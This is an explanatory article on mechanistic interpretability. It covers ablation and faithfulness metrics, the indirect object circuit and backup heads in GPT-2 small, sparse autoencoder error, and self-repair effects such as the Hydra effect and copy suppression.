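# What circuit analyses leave unexplained, and when it points to hidden mechanism

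## Circuits, ablation and what an unexplained remainder is

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the computations inside a neural network. A researcher picks one narrow behavior, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the few internal parts that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them are called a circuit.

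A circuit explanation almost never covers everything. The circuit may perform somewhat worse on its own than the whole network does, or parts outside it may start to matter once researchers remove parts inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts incompleteness first among the limitations of such explanations, meaning that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behavior. The remainder is whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Some remainders have led researchers to mechanisms nobody had described. Others came from how the researchers measured, how they divided the network into parts, or by-products of training with no structure worth describing. Even stating this difference properly requires some technical concepts, and detecting it is harder.

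### The transformer as a running sum

Circuit researchers mostly study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

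The model turns text into logits through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. In their vocabulary, a component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by addition. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

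Two kinds of component write to the stream. The first, an attention head, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds to the stream a mixture of what it read there, in those proportions. A layer contains several heads. They are algebraically equivalent to separate heads whose outputs add up, so researchers can study each one individually, although textbooks usually present them as one block. The second kind, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the resulting numbers (its neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix before writing to the stream.

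So the stream at the end of the model is

final stream = token encoding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

and one last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final stream into logits. A matrix acts on a sum term by term, so every component has its own identifiable share in every logit. (There is a complication: the model rescales the stream just before the unembedding, and the shares add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed.) Without this additivity it would be much harder to hand out credit for an output part by part.

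Circuit studies often use the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be Mary. Researchers measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. A difference of 3 makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John, since the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to put a name in this place, so the difference measures only the choice between the two names.

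### Removing parts and scoring what is left

The basic experiment is ablation. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace a component's output with another value, and let the rest of the computation continue. They have to choose which value to use as the replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a head outputs nearly the same large vector on every prompt, training has shaped the later layers around that constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with whatever the head contributes to the task, so the resulting damage is a poor measure of that contribution.

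Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, for example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which keeps the template but has no right answer. Both methods keep the model closer to its normal activations than zero ablation does. However, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they remove only the information that varies across the prompts and leave in place what is common to all of them. A circuit for the John-and-Mary sentence therefore has to include the components that determine that a name comes next under zero ablation, but can omit them under mean ablation over sentences of the same form, because the averaged outputs still carry that information. The choice of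 ablation partly defines the task, and the resulting scores can change a good deal with it.

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the intact model. Miller and colleagues use this measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit alone ÷ logit difference of the whole model) × 100%

If the whole model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit alone reaches 3.2, faithfulness is 80% and the remainder is 0.8 logits, or 20%. If the circuit alone reaches 4.6, faithfulness is 115%, which means that the parts outside the circuit, taken together, reduce the whole model's logit difference. A score below zero would mean that the circuit alone gives John the higher logit. The remainder can therefore be positive or negative, and an overshoot needs explaining as much as a shortfall does.

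Average faithfulness can completely hide a circuit's errors on individual prompts. If the model has a difference of 4.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit gives 2.0 on one and 6.0 on the other, average faithfulness is 100%, though the circuit is off by half on both. Miller and colleagues therefore want a good circuit to have a good mean score and scores that vary little between prompts.

Faithfulness also depends on which score counts as zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first subtracts the fully ablated model's score from the scores of both the circuit and the intact model. If the fully ablated model in the example still had a logit difference of 1.0, the circuit's faithfulness would be (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0), or 73%. The remainder would be 27% instead of 20%, even though the network and the circuit are unchanged. A companion measure, completeness,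 tests whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when researchers remove the same parts from both.

### Direct and total effect

Faithfulness grades a whole circuit. For the importance of a single component, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take two definitions from causal inference, the formal study of cause and effect:

total effect = output after changing the component and recomputing everything downstream − original output

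direct effect = output after changing the component while holding all other components at their original values − original output

Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer because the residual stream is a running sum of component outputs. Applying the unembedding to one component's output, with the normalization scale held fixed, gives that component's direct contribution to the logits.

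An ablation's total effect can be smaller or larger in magnitude than its direct effect. Suppose a head's own output adds 2.0 to the logit difference, so ablating it has a direct effect of −2.0. If the logit difference falls by only 0.5, later components must have changed their outputs and supplied the other 1.5. This is called self-repair, and it makes an important component look unimportant when judged by ablation alone. Conversely, an early head may have zero direct effect but a large total effect because later heads depend on its output. Outputs at token positions before the last can affect the next-word prediction only in this indirect way, since an attention head has to carry the information to the final position.

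Looking for a circuit by direct effect and looking by total effect will both leave a remainder, but its contents will differ. The first method tends to miss early components that act through later ones, and the second tends to miss components whose loss the rest of the model can compensate for.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error

Engineers built models out of heads and MLP layers, but these may not be the right units for understanding the computation. Individual neurons may not be either, since they often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. McGrath and colleagues, who ablated whole layers, conceded that layers were probably too coarse and that the correct unit of analysis was still unclear.

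The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt at better units. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors that occur at one chosen place in the model. It has a large dictionary of directions, called features, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. In slightly simplified form:

x = SAE(x) + error(x)

SAE(x) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

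Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, the d's are the feature directions, and the f's measure how strongly each feature is present. For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. Training reduces the squared length of the error while limiting how many features can be active, through either a penalty or a fixed cap. These aims conflict, so some error always remains.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies that error itself, and uses "dark matter" to mean the variance the error represents. The first equation is true by definition, because the error is the activation minus the reconstruction. This subtraction gives a vector for every token, with a direction as well as a size, so the error contains more information than a missing 20% of a logit difference. A researcher can look for patterns in it or feed it back into the model.

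The usual summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the bars stand for the length of a vector. An FVU of 0.10 means that the squared error amounts to a tenth of the activations' total variance.

Like faithfulness, the share of variance left unexplained depends heavily on the denominator. In some models, a few activation values are so large that nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one such model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where only about one part in 890 of the variance lies outside that direction. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two figures are consistent, since 33% of one part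 in 890 is about 0.04%, but a reader who saw only the first would think that almost nothing was left unexplained.

### What "noise" can mean here

Calling a small remainder noise can be misleading in a trained network, because the forward pass, the computation that leads from prompt to logits, involves no chance. The same weights and prompt give the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Randomness enters only afterwards, if a program draws the next token from the model's probabilities. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers studying such a network are in the reverse of the usual position in causal research, because they know every parameter of the causal model and can intervene anywhere in it, but have very little idea what the parameters mean.

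So noise must mean something other than chance events inside the network. It may be variation that does not affect the output, where activations differ between two prompts in a direction that no later component uses. It may also come from leftover weights. Training starts from random numbers and does not remove every useless connection, and the connections that remain compute something reproducible that has no short description. Or it may be sampling variation in the evaluation, which depends on the prompts and replacement values a researcher happened to draw. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these reduced the ablated layer's direct contribution to about zero, but individual draws differed substantially. More draws reduce sampling variation but do not change the effects of unused directions or leftover weights.

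These senses are easy to confuse. Engels and colleagues recount a finding by Gao and colleagues, who measured the reconstruction error of SAEs with larger and larger dictionaries. The best-fitting curve was a power law plus a constant, which levels off above zero however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations might contain a part with denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise. That could well be right, and it would explain why a sum of a few directions cannot capture this part. But the part would still be a fixed function of the prompt, and later layers might depend on it, which would take an intervention to find out.

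### Rival readings of a remainder

The circuit discussed earlier recovers 80% of the logit difference. There are at least five possible explanations for the other 20%, and we would expect something different under each.

1. A component is missing. Some head or MLP layer outside the circuit does part of the work. Adding it should close a good share of the gap, including on prompts that played no role in finding it.
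2. The units of description are wrong. The mechanism is there, but it runs across heads, or occupies a small part of one, so that no list of whole heads captures it. Longer lists help only slowly, while a different way of dividing up the network helps a lot.
3. The intervention produced it. The ablation pushed the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, or deleted something the task does not involve, or set off self-repair. The remainder should then change when the method of ablation changes.
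4. It is sampling variation. Another set of prompts would have given another number, and a larger set should bring it towards a stable value.
5. It consists of structureless leftovers. Many small contributions add up to 20%, and there is no description of them much shorter than the weights themselves.

Several of these can be true of the same remainder, but they require different evidence. Researchers can show that a component was missing by finding it, whereas the claim that the remainder has no structure rests mostly on someone having searched for structure and found none, so it is only as strong as that search.

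In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill called the step from a remainder to a hidden cause the method of residues. The investigator subtracts from a phenomenon everything that the known causes account for, and attributes what is left to the causes that remain. For this to work, the investigator must have the effects of the known causes right, and there must be no other candidate for the leftover effect. Since nobody can be quite sure that there is no other candidate, Mill wanted investigators to produce the suspected cause by itself and test it, or else derive its effect from established laws.

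Astronomers postulated unseen planets to explain discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and were right only about Uranus. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, assumed an eighth planet and calculated where it had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The point where Mercury comes nearest the sun also advanced in a way the theory did not account for, so astronomers postulated a planet closer to the sun, called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist. The theory used to calculate Mercury's expected orbit was wrong, and a satisfactory explanation had to wait for Einstein's general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the two cases to illustrate the French physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions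 behind it is false, but not which one.

A faithfulness score puts researchers in the same position as the astronomers, because it tests the circuit together with the ablation, the metric, the prompts and the division into parts. Subtracting known effects is in one way less reliable for circuits than it was for planets, because later components can react when a researcher removes earlier ones. Effects measured one at a time therefore need not add up to the whole. But researchers can remove a suspected attention head in seconds and see what changes, which Adams and Leverrier could not do with Neptune.

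## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. It is one of the most detailed circuits described in a language model, but it left 13% of the model's score unexplained. The researchers also nearly missed eight heads, and they would not have been able to tell from the size of the unexplained part that these heads were missing.

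### The task and the circuit

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

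Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. List the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out these steps. They sorted the heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
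| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first John to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second John, find the first John and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the word after the first John, using what the previous token heads wrote there |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the position to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from John |
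| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the right name's logit when the name movers are gone |

They found the heads with path patching, a technique they introduced. It needs a second prompt with three unrelated names and no right answer, like the one about Gary, Nora and Naomi. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives one head the output it had on the three-name prompt. The researcher also freezes all other heads at their original outputs, so the change can travel only along chosen paths. When the path leads straight to the logits, the result is close to the head's direct effect, but it also includes any response from the MLP layers in between.

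Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, so these heads supported the right answer. On average, 59% of their attention went to the indirect object. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's matrices alone. The name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads worked against the right answer.

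The next search was for heads that influence where the name movers look, and it turned up the four S-inhibition heads. A further step back led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and another to the previous token heads. Wang and colleagues also worked out what the S-inhibition heads send, by replacing their outputs with ones from altered prompts. The result fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

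Each signal counts as 1 if unchanged and −1 if the altered prompt inverts it, while a token signal from random names counts as 0. The name movers therefore attend less to "John" mostly because of its position in the sentence, and to a lesser extent because of the name itself.

The researchers scored the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, using averages over three-name prompts with the same template. The resulting logit difference was 0.46 lower than the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

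### Eight heads that the first search missed

Most classes contained several heads with the same function. To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only about 5%. They then repeated the path patching search on the ablated model, and heads that previously had little effect now had the largest direct effects. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

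Before the ablation, four of these eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already attend and write much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first John and copies that name, which hurts the task, while 9.7 attends to the second John and lowers that name's logit. After the ablation, the negative heads lowered the right name's logit less, and 10.7 even began to raise it. The drop was only 5% because some heads favored the right name more strongly and others worked against it less.

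In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The rise alone doesn't prove that these heads keep the logit difference high, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again and froze the eight at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing eight heads selected by their own method instead lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that the 2022 list omits some heads that compensate substantially.

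Their method ablates every candidate head twice:

growth = size of the head's effect with the name movers removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The growth score is zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions and high for a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any measure that tests heads one at a time in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, the best such measure ranked a known backup head above another head 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The growth score did so 94% of the time. That figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues drew up the list of known backups by a similar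 operation. The freezing experiment is better evidence because it doesn't use the list.

"Backup" may also be the wrong word for some of the eight. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating 9.0, 10.1 or 10.10 has about the same total effect whether or not the name movers are present. These are three of the four heads that resemble name movers, and they seem to be active all along. Other heads do change when the name movers are removed. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). These results do not flatly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects and used averages as replacement values. But they mean that the first search missed both dormant heads and heads that were already active but overshadowed by the name movers.

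### Completeness and the OR example

Measuring faithfulness could not have revealed the missing heads. Wang and colleagues explain why with a model that contains two identical parallel circuits, A and B, joined by an OR. If the logit difference is 4.0 when either circuit works and 0 when neither does, a researcher who finds A and ablates everything else will still measure 4.0. Faithfulness is then 100%, even though the researcher has missed B, which is half of the mechanism.

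The omission shows once the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model. Nothing remains of the circuit, so it scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4.0. Wang and colleagues turn this into a general test:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the whole model, and K any set of components from the circuit. A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of K. When K is empty, the formula measures the ordinary faithfulness gap. In the example, setting K to A gives |0 − 4.0| = 4.0 for the circuit that contains only A and |4.0 − 4.0| = 0 for the circuit with both halves.

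A circuit made of the entire model would pass this test trivially, so Wang and colleagues add a minimality criterion. For every component v there must be some set K such that removing v as well changes the circuit's score:

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing A while B is in place doesn't change the score, but removing A after B lowers it from 4.0 to 0, so both belong in the circuit. All 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit passed this test, some only narrowly. After the name movers and negative heads were taken out, removing head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full model's score.

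This criterion differs from a preference for small circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the OR case formally and shows that choosing the smallest faithful circuit picks out A or B, never both, and gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Intervening on a single component can distinguish these circuits. If the input is off and the researcher forces A on, the model's output turns on, whereas a circuit with only B predicts that it stays off. Only the circuit with both components predicts the model's response to every such intervention.

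Testing completeness fully would mean trying every subset of 26 heads, about 67 million in all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They removed ten random sets of heads, then each whole class, and the circuit and the model still scored similarly. Then they built sets greedily, repeatedly drawing ten random heads and removing the one that changed the circuit's score most. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

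One of these sets has only four heads: a negative head, an induction head and both previous token heads. Like most of the sets from the greedy search, it mixes heads from different classes and has no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues did not explain these sets. The score of 3.09 is the worst they found, and it is little guide to the typical set because the search looks for extremes. Still, completeness must hold for every set, and a handful of greedy runs was enough to find sets for which it fails. There could be further redundancy among the other 118 heads, or the removals could be pushing the model into states in which heads behave abnormally, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

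Closer measurement shows a gap between the circuit and the model even when a whole class of heads is removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both and compared how far the logit difference dropped in each. The difference between the two drops, the incompleteness score, was 0.47 with no backup heads in the circuit. Adding the eight backup heads documented in 2022 reduced it to 0.30, adding the eight chosen by their own method reduced it to 0.24, and adding random heads did not help. A third selection, heads with large effects of any kind in the damaged model, reduced it to 0.18. But removing those heads affected the model quite differently from removing the documented backups, so the selection with the lowest score was not the best match for the missing mechanism.

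### A worse circuit with a smaller remainder

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one without backup or negative heads. The naive circuit had 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. A researcher who judged by this gap alone would have chosen the naive circuit, with half as many heads, and concluded that it explained 97% of the behavior.

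Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, quickly showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model still did the task better than the circuit did after the same removals. Greedy search found sets that gave large incompleteness scores for both the naive and the full circuit. A small performance gap between a circuit and the model therefore did not show that little of the mechanism was hidden.

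The naive circuit probably does so well because the effects of the heads it omits cancel out. Removing both negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. By contrast, once the name movers are gone, removing six of the backup heads one after another lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.11 to 0.81. A circuit that omits both groups can therefore come close to the model's score by accident. Wang and colleagues did not break down the 0.1 this way, so this is an inference from their other measurements.

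*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same kind of opposition in a much larger circuit. On their own, 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. With 110 more heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. Many late heads suppress the answer, so the score depends as much on the balance between heads that promote the answer and heads that suppress it as on how much of the mechanism the circuit covers.

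### Why searches miss parallel branches

Backup heads are an instance of the OR problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out which searches fail on this problem. They distinguished three ways components can combine and built a tiny transformer for each. Each transformer has two heads that both output 1, except in the additive version, where the second head outputs 1.5.

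| Heads left in place | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most search methods start from the top row and remove one head at a time. This finds both heads in the AND and additive cases but neither in the OR case, where removing a single head doesn't change the output. A search can also start from the bottom row, with the model running on a corrupted prompt, and restore one head at a time. This finds both heads in the OR and additive cases but neither in the AND case.

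When either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, a greedy search that makes each removal permanent will discard the first one it tests and keep the second, so its result depends on the order of testing. A gradient method that rates each connection with all others in place finds neither. Differences between repeated runs can therefore reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds, and circuits found by removal alone varied more between runs than circuits found by combining removal and restoration.

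They then ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and sorted the connections by which search had found them. The OR connections almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND connections joined heads with different roles, as when an induction head depends on a previous token head. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from removal alone, but cutting them out of the model did more damage. The sorting works only if both searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, additive connections are misclassified as AND or OR.

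Vaidyanathan and colleagues put numbers on the masking. For name mover 9.9, they compared removing the head on the normal prompt with restoring it on the three-name prompt:

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

0.29 = 2.58 − 2.28 (with rounding)

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads when it alone is restored, but it ranks twelfth when it alone is removed, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoring and between 15th and 128th by removing. However, restoring misses almost all the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, since a prompt with three different names contains no repetition for them to signal.

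Logic gates capture only part of this. Neither an AND nor an OR contains a component like 11.2, which hurts when its partners are present and helps when they are gone. The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit, taken as a group, also changes sign, but in the opposite direction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablated only the 26 circuit heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is in place and subtract 1.08 when it is gone. (The remainder of 1.44 is larger than 0.46 partly because the ablation is different.) Since the sign of their contribution depends on the circuit, the 1.44 does not measure what these heads do by themselves.

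If parallel branches are common, one task should often have several faithful circuits. In networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several that reproduced the behavior with zero error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions about linearity, that faithful circuits with little overlap exist. In larger models, the frequency of alternative circuits seems to vary. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found them often when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less often when it was high.

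Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models, including GPT-2, choose between living and lifeless causes in sentences such as "The [patient] was [verb] by the". Cutting the 20 most important connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. When the researchers deleted the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong replacement. This is decent evidence against a second compact circuit, although the search could miss compensation spread thinly over many connections.

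### Prompts with two repeated names

The three-step algorithm removes repeated names, so a model that uses it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. On these prompts the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the added sentence named John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

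The model still preferred the right name in 77% of cases, even though the algorithm as stated would have no name left to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit alone on prompts of this kind. They expected the circuit to fail, but it outperformed the full model.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
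|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

They traced the overshoot to the ablation. On ordinary prompts only John repeats, so the circuit includes connections from the second John to the duplicate token heads and leaves out those from other words. On the new prompts, ablating those other connections removes the information that Mary occurs twice, so the remaining heads receive the input of an easier prompt with only one repeated name. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second John and the second Mary, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to John.

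When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second Mary, the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62, which is 77% of the model's. For prompts with three Marys, restoring 20 connections lowered it from 3.17 to 0.97, compared with the model's 1.23. Neither repair required a new head. The overshoot was an artifact of the ablation, but it led to the discovery of real inputs to known heads that the original prompts could not have revealed. How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Both the model and the repaired circuit do better when Mary comes first, and previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name appears first, so it may help make the choice.

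### What the score did not cover

Wang and colleagues showed what information the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John" and pass on, but report that they did not fully understand why the heads attend there. They found some other heads that influence where the S-inhibition heads attend, but these did not fully explain it. The gap is visible on prompts that repeat both names, where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

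The logit difference also excludes part of the behavior, because the subtraction cancels any general tendency to predict a name. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 small write continuations to 300 prompts and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. These failures may include continuations with no name in them, so the rates are not comparable with the 99.3% from 2022. But the templates treat the choice of object as irrelevant, and changing it could have an effect this large without changing the logit difference.

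The largest omission is the MLP layers. Every circuit in the 2022 study kept all 12 intact, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads together with 12 complete MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer in the whole model reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the later layers did little, but ablating all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Tested individually, the later layers looked as dispensable as the backup heads had. Wang and colleagues left their role to future work. The missing 13% includes none of the MLPs' contribution, because the circuits retained all of it.

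## How models compensate for removed heads and layers

Many language models compensate when researchers remove a head or a whole layer. This is called self-repair, and backup heads are one case of it. The compensation could come from a spare mechanism that is idle until another part fails. It could also be a side effect of the ablation itself, or of machinery that the intact model uses for another purpose.

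Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as follows:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the correct next token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is negative if the logit falls by more than 0.5, which means that later components now contribute less to the logit too. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

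Like a circuit's remainder, this number is the result of a subtraction, and quite different causes can produce the same value.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon after the Hydra, the mythical monster whose heads grew back. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct completion is "baseball". On each prompt, they resample-ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, and compared how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's top prediction before and after the ablation.

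Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, since ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the top token's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers lowered that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

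McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component that copies an input u, and f is a later component that can respond to x:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u

With u = 2, setting x to zero has these results:

| | f in the intact model | y in the intact model | f after ablation | y after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
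| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both rows the ablation removes a direct effect of 2 and leaves y unchanged, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 2 both times. Their term "self-repair" covers both rows, but in the toy model the term refers only to the second. Under erasure, f already opposes x in the intact model, whereas under self-repair in the narrow sense, f contributes nothing until x is removed.

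When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers of the Chinchilla model, both responses occurred and together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This Hydra effect was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But at that layer, nearly all the response came from MLP layers that erased less. Attention layers contributed much more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

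Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one. The Chinchilla model compensates even though its developers used no dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it may still have encouraged backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would encourage robustness in the same way as dropout.

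Training on a task can increase the measured compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly during further training on the indirect object task, until its behavior shifted abruptly. Self-repair in logits can grow simply because the head's direct effect has grown, leaving more to repair, so the model did not necessarily become better at compensating.

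### Copy suppression

The most detailed account of a component that opposes the prediction in the intact model concerns head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads in the indirect object circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced its behavior to three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred, here "love".
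2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head does this on ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where the head mattered most and found all three steps in 80% of the sample. Ablating the head slightly raises the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Suppression is therefore useful to the intact model, even though it works against the right answer in sentences about Mary and John.

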